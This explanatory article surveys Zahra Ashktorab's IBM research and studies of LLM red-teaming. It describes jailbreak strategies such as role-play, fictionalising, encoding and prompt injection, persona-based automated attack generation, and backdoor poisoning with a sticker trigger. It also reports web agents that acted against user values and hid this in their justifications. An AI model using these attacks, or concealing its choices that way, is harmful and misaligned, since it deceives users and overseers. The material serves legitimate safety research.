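# Zahra Ashktorab's research and how people red-team large language models

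## What Ashktorab has published, and what red-teaming is

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted output in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers do this as a job, as research or as a pastime. With a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they mostly write messages to the model and read its replies. Zahra Ashktorab is a researcher at IBM Research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. Much of her work is about people doing tasks together with AI systems, and since 2024 she has often studied how people and models grade the output of other models.

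As far as the public record shows, Ashktorab has not published a study of how people red-team LLMs. The *Zahra Ashktorab* page on dblp, a large open bibliography of computer science, lists 11 journal articles, 30 conference and workshop papers, a dissertation and 18 preprints, many of them early versions of the published papers. None is a study of red-teaming practice. dblp last updated the page on 29 November 2025, so it leaves out the year since. Searches in December 2026 found one later paper of hers, on AI agents that use websites, and nothing on red-teaming. Searches can miss papers, especially recent ones or ones with many authors, so such a study may still exist.

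For the IBM Research study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan, Oguine and Badillo-Urquiola interviewed people who build and evaluate red-teaming datasets. Ashktorab is not an author, but Adriana Alvarado Garcia also works at IBM, and Karla Badillo-Urquiola wrote two earlier papers with Ashktorab, one about grieving for a pet on social media and one about Facebook's reaction buttons. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows Ashktorab and these two researchers on separate projects, both completed in December 2025. Alvarado Garcia and Badillo-Urquiola worked with specialists in young people's online safety on datasets for detecting harmful LLM output. Ashktorab worked with two IBM colleagues and two Notre Dame computer scientists on tools for evaluating generative AI by standards that users help to write.

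### Where red-teaming comes from

Red-teaming began in the United States military, which ran simulations in the 1960s to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). A red team played the adversary and tried to compromise a system, while a blue team defended the system and had to fix its weaknesses. Security specialists later applied the method to computer networks and airports, and it then spread to machine learning.

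Attacking an LLM takes less technical skill than breaking into a network, because anyone who can write a sentence can try to get a chatbot to give harmful answers. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, trace the new style of testing to the opacity of the models, which requires red-teamers to interact with the system and play malicious users in ordinary language. Suppose a red-teamer wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. They might first ask directly. If the model refuses, they can ask again as a novelist who needs a realistic scene, or break the question into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several turns.

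The chipmaker NVIDIA describes LLM red-teaming as giving a model inputs to see whether its outputs can be pushed outside acceptable standards. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which reviews past exercises, lists manual ones published in 2021 and 2022. NVIDIA dates the activity to 2023, but that is probably when companies began to do it routinely.

Red-teaming differs from ordinary model testing, as *Operationalizing a Threat Model* also notes. In an ordinary evaluation, researchers give a model a fixed set of questions and count its mistakes. A red-teamer looks for an input that makes the model fail, and changes approach after each reply. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it, because the red-teamer chose the input to cause it.

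Beyond this, people disagree about what "red-teaming" covers and how to do it. Some practitioners use the word only for one language model attacking another. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way of instructing red-teamers, reports a lack of consensus on best practice, which makes the results of different exercises hard to compare. Developers cite red-teaming to reassure officials and the public, and regulators increasingly ask for it, but two companies can both truthfully report that they red-teamed a model after doing very different amounts and kinds of work.

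### The steps of an exercise

A red-teaming exercise starts with choosing which harms to look for and who will look for them. Meta's preparation of the Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, is a well-known early case. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that Meta assembled 350 people from various professional backgrounds, who wrote attacks on subjects including human trafficking, racial discrimination and privacy violations. The work took months and went through several rounds.

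The two choices depend on each other. A tester without medical training may get a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose and not notice. Organisers have responded by recruiting specialists. Among the manual exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* sorts by expertise, nine used subject experts and four used expert red-teamers, with one exercise counted in both groups. Two used crowdworkers, people who do small paid or voluntary tasks in large numbers. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, observe that concern about psychological and social harm has brought mental health professionals into red-teaming, but they warn that relying on this one profession may be specific to some cultures and may shut other people out.

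Next, the red-teamers devise attacks. An input written to check how a system behaves is called a test case, and either a person or a language model can write one. *Large Language Model Safety* therefore divides the field into manual and automated red-teaming, and describes the manual kind as effective but costly and slow. A program can send thousands of test cases overnight, but many may be variations on a single idea. The two methods are easy to combine. A person can find an attack that works and have a model produce a hundred versions of it, or a model can suggest test cases for a person to choose from and edit.

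Then somebody has to decide which outputs are harmful. The organisers need a criterion, a written rule for grading outputs, such as "the response contains steps that a reader could follow to injure someone". This rule is harder to apply when an answer contains only half of the steps, or steps that would not work. Most writing about manual red-teaming covers the attacks rather than the grading. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* classifies 17 exercises as prompting, in which the participants' role was to write the attacks, and only four as evaluation.

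People can grade a few hundred outputs by hand. For larger numbers, many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against a written criterion. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) say the method spread because the alternatives have limits. Older automatic measures score a text by its overlap with a reference answer written by a person, but much of what an LLM produces has no reference answer. Human grading is expensive and does not scale. Pan and colleagues add that the trustworthiness and reliability of LLM judges remain a significant concern.

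The verdicts feed into the figure that teams most often report, the attack success rate: the share of attempts whose output the judge, human or machine, deems harmful. If 30 of 200 attempts produce output that the judge marks as harmful, the rate is 15%. The figure depends on the judge as well as on the model under attack. Let *p* be the true share of harmful outputs, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

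measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If a model produces harmful output in 10% of attempts, and a judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 13.5%. A third of the attacks recorded as successful are then false alarms. That share is higher for a safer model, because more of its outputs are harmless. With a true rate of 1% and the same judge, the measured rate would be nearly 6%, and most of the flagged outputs would be harmless.

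The attack success rate also depends on whether red-teamers count replies or test cases, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If a red-teamer sends one test case ten times and gets one harmful reply, the rate is 10% when counted by reply, but the test case still works for an attacker willing to keep resending it.

Finally, the red-teamers report what they found to the developers, who try to fix it. The developers can train the model further on examples of the failure or change its standing instructions. They can also add a guardrail model, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as risky so that the system can block them or pass them to a person for review. One example is IBM's Granite Guardian, which Ashktorab co-authored with many others. A guardrail model does much the same job as an LLM judge, since both assess text, but they are mainly used in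 different settings. A judge can work slowly through a finished transcript, while a guardrail model in a live product has to decide before the user sees the reply, and its mistakes affect real users. A fix can make the model refuse harmless requests, or block one wording of an attack but miss another, so careful teams attack the repaired system again.

### From cyberbullying to LLM judges

Ashktorab's early research was about harm that people do to each other online. She received her doctorate in human-computer interaction from the University of Maryland in 2017, with a dissertation called *Designing Cyberbullying Prevention and Mitigation Tools*. The year before, she and Jessica Vitak had published a study in which teenagers helped design such tools. In 2017 she was also second author, after Jennifer Golbeck, of a large labelled collection of texts for research on online harassment. People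 who build such a collection have to decide whether each text is harassment, and people who grade red-teaming results face much the same kind of decision.

By 2019 she was a research staff member at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Center. According to O'Reilly's *Zahra Ashktorab* (2019), a speaker's biography for a technology conference, she studied social technologies, AI systems and their influence on how users behave, using both quantitative and qualitative methods. At that conference she and her colleague Casey Dugan challenged the audience to work out the backdoor in a hacked classifier. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training so that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. A paper on the Backdoor Game, which is built around this kind of attack, followed in 2021. Of the work she published before chatbots like ChatGPT arrived, it is the closest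 to red-teaming. Also in 2019, she and six co-authors wrote *CHI4EVIL*, on creative speculation about the harm that research in her field might do.

Most of her papers from 2019 to 2023 are about people and AI systems working together. She studied how users want a chatbot to recover when a conversation breaks down, and how people see an AI partner in a cooperative game. From 2021 she and her colleagues also studied data labelling, in which people attach categories to examples so that a model can learn from them, with an AI system suggesting the labels. Suggestions can save time, but they can also lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's suggestion or verdict when it is wrong. One of the 2021 papers has "overreliance" in its title, and a later study examined the problem among people who wrote training data with an LLM's help. It tested cognitive forcing functions, which are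 design features that make people think for themselves before they accept what the AI offers. Red-teamers face a similar risk of overreliance when they let a model draft test cases or pre-grade outputs.

In 2024 Ashktorab's emphasis moved to evaluation. Her paper with Pan reports interviews with eight domain experts about EvaluLLM, an early design for an LLM judge that users could set up to their own specifications. EvalAssist and MetricMate followed. EvalAssist is a web application for writing and refining the criteria a judge applies, and MetricMate helps people generate criteria. Her 2025 papers also cover chatbot apologies, practice sessions for peer counsellors and meeting scheduling.

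Her latest known paper appeared in March 2026 and lists her at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, which is the most recent evidence of where she works. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a user's values steer an AI agent that clicks through websites on the user's behalf. The team built copies of six kinds of site, including a shop, a flight search and a restaurant guide, and set 14 tasks on them. They gave four agents instructions that expressed one of 12 values or preferences, or none. Agents without this guidance took the shortest path to finishing the task, while those with it used search filters more and chose results that matched the user's stated values.

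In six of the tasks, the researchers added discount labels, best-seller stars and similar promotions. These frequently led the agents to act against the user's values, and the agents then gave justifications that hid this. The promotions are a little like an attack, since they are placed on a page to see whether they change what the agent does. But the team was testing whose preferences an agent follows when it shops or books a flight, not trying to make it do harm.

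## How red-teamers work, as studied by other researchers

Three interview studies describe red-teamers' work in detail. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked LLMs. PLOS One published the study in January 2025, but the interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and asked each to suggest others. They also invited interviewees to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. They labelled passages in the transcripts and built an account of the activity from the labels, instead of testing a hypothesis. One interviewee joined them for this analysis.

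For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work. Some worked for technology companies, others for universities, contractors or government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and some of the study's counts are out of 15.

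The IBM-led study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* is based on interviews with 22 people, 12 of whom had made their own red-teaming datasets (collections of test cases) and 10 of whom had reused existing ones. The researchers searched public platforms for such datasets, listed 107 suitable people behind them and invited 76. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students.

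Interviews with a few dozen people can show that a practice exists and how those involved explain it, but not how common it is. Inie and colleagues make this point and mostly avoid counting who held which view. The three groups also differ so much that a contrast between the studies may only reflect who took part. Company red-teamers are hard to recruit. The IBM-led study invited 16 people in industry, and only three agreed. Few people would also admit to a researcher that they had attacked a model to do harm.

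### Who does the work

The people Inie and colleagues met included research scientists, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test them) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. Some red-teamed for a living, and one hobbyist said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

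In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) use existing accounts, rather than new fieldwork, to describe a wider workforce. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers for an early exercise, and more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Employees have more job security than any of these groups, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task or raise concerns publicly.

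In the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, red-teamers were often junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns. One company recruited particularly aggressive users of its product and placed them among its professional testers.

### Two definitions of red-teaming

In the winter of 2022–23, people who red-teamed language models had no agreed name for the activity. In a study by Inie and colleagues, six participants called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" and defined it by five features. Red-teamers look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand and build on attacks that others have shared. They also have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, in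 that they try things out on a system they do not really understand.

A doctoral student who participated in the study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described red-teaming as "using one language model to attack another model" until the second contradicts itself. Another participant had studied forum users who manipulated a chatbot by hand, and felt the need to explain why this counted as red-teaming, since it was not the "technological" kind.

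Defining red-teaming as manual excludes most published methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. It is also unclear whether the definition covers mixed methods, such as that of a red-teamer in China who collected false news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite each of them in many versions. The word "manual" partly reflects the study design of Inie and colleagues, who knew of automated attacks but were interested in people who wrote their own.

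Defining red-teaming as one model attacking another leaves out hobbyists, volunteers and much of the paid workforce. It also hides the human decisions in an automated run, since someone still has to choose the harms, write the attacking model's instructions and decide what counts as success. A definition that covers both human and automated attacks is more useful, as long as anyone reporting results says who or what wrote the attacks.

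### How red-teamers find attacks

Inie and colleagues sorted what their interviewees did into 12 strategies, made up of 35 more specific techniques. The strategies fall into five categories.

| Category | Strategies | What the red-teamer does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylising | Changes the form of the message, or adds text that competes with the developer's instructions |
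| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | Uses moves that might sway a person, such as starting with a small request and building up |
| Possible worlds | Emulation, world building | Describes a setting in which different rules apply |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres, re-storying, role-playing | Presents the request as part of a story, game or role |
| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Takes advantage of how models work, for example by requesting many replies or asking the model itself for ideas |

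People chose their attacks largely by intuition. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most kept no orderly record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. One interviewee used a grid, with kinds of attack along one side and characteristics such as race, gender and age along the other, to see where a model failed most.

Many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the study came out, partly because red-teamers had shared them openly and developers had fixed the weaknesses. The researchers expect broad strategies to last longer than particular techniques. The interviews are now four years old, so the list is more useful for suggesting ideas than for finding attacks that still work.

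Of the 22 dataset builders in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 20 saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They wanted a high attack success rate and test cases that covered as much of the space as possible. The other two treated it more like detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages, although one participant pointed out that some models are easier to break later in a conversation.

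Ten participants reused existing datasets, which saves work and makes results easier to compare with earlier papers. But they also adopted someone else's idea of harm. One found that BeaverTails, a popular dataset, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but most entries reworded the same few. Another removed 100 copyright test cases from a dataset because he disagreed with the labels. Datasets built from scratch also reflect their creators' views. A team collecting examples of stigma kept only those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

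Participants were often unsure what to count as harmful. One researcher working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another said that only a specialist could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 participants had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming.

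The instructions that organisers give also affect what red-teamers find. To measure this, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* took instructions from five real exercises with human participants and had a language model rewrite them into 45 sets, each naming one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail. A model then wrote 100 attacks from each set for use against each of five other models or versions of itself, 22,500 in all.

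Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that did not, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Against one well-defended model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%. The researchers think that naming a severe harm outright triggered refusals. The study cites Ashktorab's EvalAssist paper, alongside earlier work on red-teaming, for the concern that instructions can be too narrow or too broad.

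The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model under attack. So if a company reports few failures in some area, its instructions may be part of the reason. The figures for examples and definitions are less certain, because those features came with particular sets of instructions and something else in the wording may explain the difference. The experiment also used a model rather than people as the attacker. People can ask what an instruction means or ignore it, and may react differently.

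### Obstacles inside organisations

Red-teaming often starts late. In the study by Ren and colleagues, eleven participants described work that began after developers had built the software, and four described work that began just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean an expensive redesign. One team testing weather software fabricated disaster warnings and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. Managers at first liked the fake warnings, which the team had made entertaining, and considered using them to promote the product on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. A red-teamer at another company said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team should win.

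Managers can also limit a test without open conflict, by asking for no more than regulators require. For one government chatbot, red-teamers received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass this test and still give dangerous medical advice. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant firm on AI safety, which was enough to avoid attention. Both cases come from China, which has its own rules on AI-generated content. They may not carry over to other countries, though the incentive to do the minimum is probably more general.

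Ren and colleagues also found that red-teamers who know how their coworkers trained a model tend to look for weaknesses in the training and miss other weaknesses. One manager told his team to skip attacks already described online, on the risky assumption that the engineers had fixed them.

Few participants described much help from their employers. Eleven of 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The study came out in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so their view of the tools may be out of date. Some of the most useful help came from outside the workplace. Professional red-teamers told Inie and colleagues that they had picked up techniques from strangers on Twitter, and some belonged to an invitation-only chat group for red-teamers at different companies.

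University researchers depend on AI companies for access to many of the strongest models. One participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said that OpenAI had cut off his lab's access for breaking the company's terms of use, because the research involved producing harmful text.

### What the work costs red-teamers

Red-teamers spend much of their time looking at material that companies do not want users to see. Most of the companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One participant said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". The strain was worst for people who worked with images and video, especially those who had to label pornographic or violent material for hours.

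At one company, managers gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women. A woman on the team said that a male colleague had resigned and told her the work had affected his sex life. According to Ren and colleagues, managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to leave. This is largely one person's account of one workplace, so it doesn't show how widespread the practice is.

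Pendse and colleagues argue that playing the malicious user adds to the strain red-teamers face from reading the replies. A red-teamer may spend an afternoon pretending to be someone who wants to hurt a child. The paper compares red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and looks at how those professions protect their workers. It makes a good case that the risk is real but does not measure how many red-teamers are affected.

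Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the psychological effects of red-teaming on 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as less able. Participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice, and filled in questionnaires before and after.

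Participants' own experience helped them devise attacks. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, so he built an attack around such a parent. The group made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many enjoyed helping to protect others, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

But distress rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08, so the average increase was slightly larger than the typical variation in how much participants changed. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount, and participants became more conscious of the stigma. Their regard for their group also fell, though that result was barely statistically significant and the researchers tested many measures. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of provoking the insults from that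 of reading them.

### What the researchers recommend

Ren and colleagues want red-teaming to start early, while a design is still easy to change, and continue throughout development. They also want red-teamers to learn more about users, including malicious ones. The researchers got vague answers when they asked whom the testing was meant to protect. They admit, though, that research on users would add to the load on people already under strain.

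*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* recommends tests based on realistic situations for particular groups, such as teenagers who use chatbots as companions. It also recommends that specialists help define the risks and that evaluators assess whole conversations. Some evidence supports assessing whole conversations. The paper cites work by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English. None of the three interview studies tested its own recommendations.

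*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* proposes the easiest change, publishing the instructions along with the results. If the full text would help attackers, organisers could at least describe its main features, such as the harms it lists and whether it gives examples.

Involving the people a model might harm is more difficult. Kim and colleagues' precautions included turning away seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, letting participants stop at any time with full pay, and offering a breathing exercise and information about free counselling. No one reported lasting distress, but five of the 20 participants reacted badly, one with a pounding heart and others with feelings of shame. The researchers recommended follow-up support because of these reactions.

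## Devising attacks and test cases with AI help

Most of the red-teamers in the interview studies wrote their attacks themselves. A language model can now draft an attack in seconds, leaving the red-teamer to decide which drafts to use, change or throw away. Ashktorab has studied this kind of decision in two settings outside red-teaming: writing replies to employees' questions and making up examples to test an LLM judge. Before that, she worked on a game about attacks on image classifiers. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which Ashktorab did not co-author, tested AI suggestions in red-teaming itself.

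### The Backdoor Game

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by tampering with the examples it learns from, which security researchers call poisoning the training data. For example, if the classifier is meant to tell road signs apart, the attacker could add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker on them and label them as speed limits. The trained classifier still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes standard tests, but it misclassifies stop signs that have the sticker.

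For *The Design and Development of a Game to Study Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021), Ashktorab and 11 co-authors built a game in which players tried out several poisoned classifiers and uploaded their own pictures of the trigger objects. The team interviewed eight people who had played a first version, then released the game to 68 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. New ways of interacting with the classifiers emerged during play. The team recommended improvements to the game and suggested that researchers could use such a game to learn which objects work best as triggers and to collect a wide variety of them from the public.

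IBM had been working on the idea for some years. Dugan, Geyer and colleagues presented a game at a machine learning conference in *Game for Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Activation Clustering* (2018). Seven of that paper's eight authors later worked on the 2021 paper. In 2019, Ashktorab and Dugan presented a game called "Guess the Backdoor". According to O'Reilly (2019), players had to find the trigger with activation clustering, a method for detecting poisoned data. It compares a network's internal activity on training images that share a label. If stop signs with stickers are labelled as speed limit signs, they tend to form their own cluster.

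The people who ran the game knew what set off each backdoor, whereas red-teamers testing a chatbot usually don't know what weaknesses it has. The players also worked with pictures, so the study offers little guidance on how to word an attack. Asking the public for triggers is the most transferable part of the study, because a large group will think of objects that a small team of engineers would not.

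### What people do with wrong suggestions

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) studied overreliance among 34 IBM employees, about a quarter of whom worked in human resources (HR). The company wanted sample conversations for training an HR chatbot, but having two people write each one was slow and expensive. The alternative was to have one person correct a model's replies. In each of eight tasks, participants saw an employee's question, a policy document and a reply suggested by AI, then submitted their own version of the reply.

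Four of the eight suggestions were hallucinations, meaning plausible answers that the document did not support. In one task, the AI suggested that an employee could use a corporate credit card to book a hotel for a private trip, but the policy called for a personal card.

The researchers also tested three cognitive forcing functions. Each participant got one of them, switched on for half of the tasks:

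- **Formulate** made participants write their own answer before they saw the AI's.
- **Read First** showed them the policy document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight** coloured the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the AI's answer.

Four of the researchers graded the replies with six yes/no questions about accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document, without seeing which condition each reply came from. Replies averaged 5.77 when the suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination. Participants used at least part of 92% of the sound suggestions but only 13% of the hallucinated ones.

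However, the hallucinations and the sound suggestions appeared with different questions, so harder questions may explain some of the drop in quality. When an employee asked how long maternity leave was, the correct reply was that the agent did not know and the employee should ask a manager.

None of the forcing functions significantly reduced the damage. The researchers credit them with improving quality overall, but that effect was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.079). Some participants disliked the extra work of writing an answer first, and one complained that the highlighting nearly always marked the wrong passage.

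The researchers also warn that forcing functions can backfire. When the feature was off, people in the Formulate group used the AI's text in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people who had found the extra step tiring relied on the AI once that step was gone, and they recommend using such features only when the model's confidence in its answer is low. The evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09) and each group had only about a dozen people.

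Twelve participants used a hallucinated suggestion at least once. Some copied it whole, while others added the correct answer to it, telling the employee in a single reply to use the corporate card and then the personal card. One person in the Formulate group first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's answer, they replaced this with a confident reply based on the hallucination.

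That person never pressed the copy button. The graders found AI text in 142 replies, and 45 of those were also written without pressing it, so an organisation that only logs copying would miss about a third of the cases. The study's figures for the opposite mistake, ignoring good suggestions, are inconsistent. The researchers class 19 of the 34 participants as never having used a good suggestion, which is impossible if the group used 92% of them.

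The suggestions came from Flan-T5-XXL, which is far weaker than current models, and from a version of it trained further for this kind of conversation. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but those might be harder to spot.

Bad suggestions also matter less in some parts of red-teaming than in an HR department. If a model drafts a weak attack, the target refuses it and little is lost. An attack also does not have to be true. Overreliance is more dangerous when nothing exposes the error, such as when a model supplies the expected verdict for a test case or a medical fact that the grading depends on. These are inferences from the HR study, which involved no attacks.

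### Test cases for an LLM judge

Red-teamers who use an LLM judge need test cases for the judge as well as for the model under attack. Before they trust the judge to flag toxic replies, they need to test it on toxic, harmless and borderline replies. Ashktorab and her colleagues added a generator for such examples to EvalAssist, IBM's tool for setting up LLM judges, and described the generator in two papers in November 2025.

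In *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) explain how a language model can generate test cases. The user chooses a subject area, a length, a persona for the model to adopt (such as an angry customer) and the number of examples for each possible verdict. For borderline cases, the model first describes what would fall between the verdicts. It then invents any context the example needs, such as a customer's question, and writes a response to fit the chosen verdict. The user can select part of the result and have the model rephrase, lengthen, shorten or replace it.

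Readers would not always give a generated example the verdict it was meant to receive. In the paper's worked example, the prompt asks for a toxic reply to a question about billing details, and the model's reply complains mildly that the customer portal "might be a little finicky". Few people would call that toxic. The researchers introduce it as a borderline case, so they may have printed the wrong prompt. They also report that some models refuse to write an example on the grounds that it is harmful, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs examples of harmful output.

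Before building the generator, the team interviewed five IBM practitioners, who had three main worries about synthetic data:

- **Circularity.** If a model writes the test and then takes it or grades it, the scores can look good without proving much. One practitioner feared that models would just echo their own patterns.
- **Compounded bias.** Each round of generation can exaggerate the errors of the last. Another practitioner called synthetic data a "copy of a copy".
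- **Missing edge cases.** Many of the five doubted that a model could reliably write the ambiguous examples that test a system hardest.

Only one of the five said they often used synthetic data. The borderline setting addresses the worry about edge cases. To reduce circularity, Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend using one model to write the examples and another to judge them.

In *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate*, Do, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the generator but did not follow this advice, using Llama 3.3 70B for both jobs. They recruited 24 people who evaluated text at a large technology company. Each participant wrote one criterion for biased news sentences and another for polite and impolite requests. Participants used the generator for one task. For the other, they found their own test cases and could use ten real examples, which thirteen of them did.

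Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the generator, mostly because it was fast and produced varied examples. Participants made an average of 9.1 test cases with it and 5.2 without it, in about the same time and with no significant difference in how hard the work felt. But the extra cases did not produce better criteria. Participants had graded 20 examples for each task beforehand. Using the finished criteria, the judge agreed with those grades 57% of the time after work with the generator and 59% after work by hand, a difference well within chance.

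Both figures are low. On the test cases that participants had used while writing their criteria, the judge agreed with them 85% of the time with the generator and 89% without. Someone who saw only those results would have thought the criterion was nearly finished. Part of the gap may come from people changing their minds about what counts as biased while they work on a definition. Even so, a red team should check its judge against examples it did not use to write the criterion.

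The generator may have discouraged people from writing criteria too narrowly. Six people working by hand pasted a specific example into their criterion or tied it to a single subject, compared with one person using the generator. Such a criterion may fail on new cases.

The generated text was also sometimes repetitive, and it lacked the slang and grammatical mistakes of real messages. This could be a serious gap for red-teamers, because real users, including malicious ones, don't write in polished, formal prose. Participants did little to vary the text, choosing on average fewer than two subject areas and two personas. One participant did use a persona as a trap, asking for unbiased text from a healthcare conspiracy theorist.

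People can catch some of these problems by reviewing the examples before using them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a later project by other researchers, includes an optional step in which reviewers accept, edit or reject each synthetic example and its label.

### AI suggestions in red-teaming

Deng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, also used personas, but to write attacks. They started with RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites a harmful request to suit a kind of risk and a style of attack. They added a persona to the rewriting instructions, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user, and ran up to 150 requests against six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In some runs they fixed the personas in advance, and in others a model invented new ones to suit each request.

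| Method | Attack success rate | Diversity of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a political strategist (expert) | about 21% | 0.553 |
| With a historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a stay-at-home mother (ordinary user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a yoga instructor (ordinary user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

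The diversity score is higher when attacks share fewer words. The historical revisionist, which moved harmful requests into the past, succeeded most often, but its attacks were more alike than those of the invented experts. The researchers consider the invented experts the best compromise between success and diversity.

The IBM practitioners' worry about circularity applies here too, because GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged whether they worked, and was one of the six targets. A story set in the 1920s can sound sinister without containing anything a reader could use, so the success rates depend on how well GPT-4o can tell the difference. All six targets are also well behind today's models.

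The researchers then gave the method to 11 people who evaluate and red-team AI systems for a living. Participants first attacked a model by hand for about ten minutes, then spent ten minutes using RainbowPlus-style categories of risk and attack. In the last half hour, they wrote their own personas, had the system produce attacks from these personas, and edited those attacks. They could ask for suggestions if they got stuck.

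All 11 participants edited their attacks in response to the suggestions, but they often used only part of the idea. One suggestion drew on a persona's interest in technology. The participant ignored the technology and presented the request as coming from a researcher with urgent work and no technical support, and the attack succeeded. Another participant compared the suggestions to cocktail recipes brainstormed with an AI, which are useful to look at but not to follow strictly. Several found the suggestions most helpful when they had been repeating the same few approaches. Even unrealistic attacks gave people ideas, whereas an unfounded suggestion in the HR study was just a mistake.

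Participants who edited the generated attacks more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that red-teamers should spend their time improving attacks rather than adding personas. This is plausible, but each edited attack is also another attempt, and more attempts bring more successes even if the editing adds nothing. The study also had only 11 participants, and the paper is inconsistent about one of them, reporting a successful attack in one passage and none in another.

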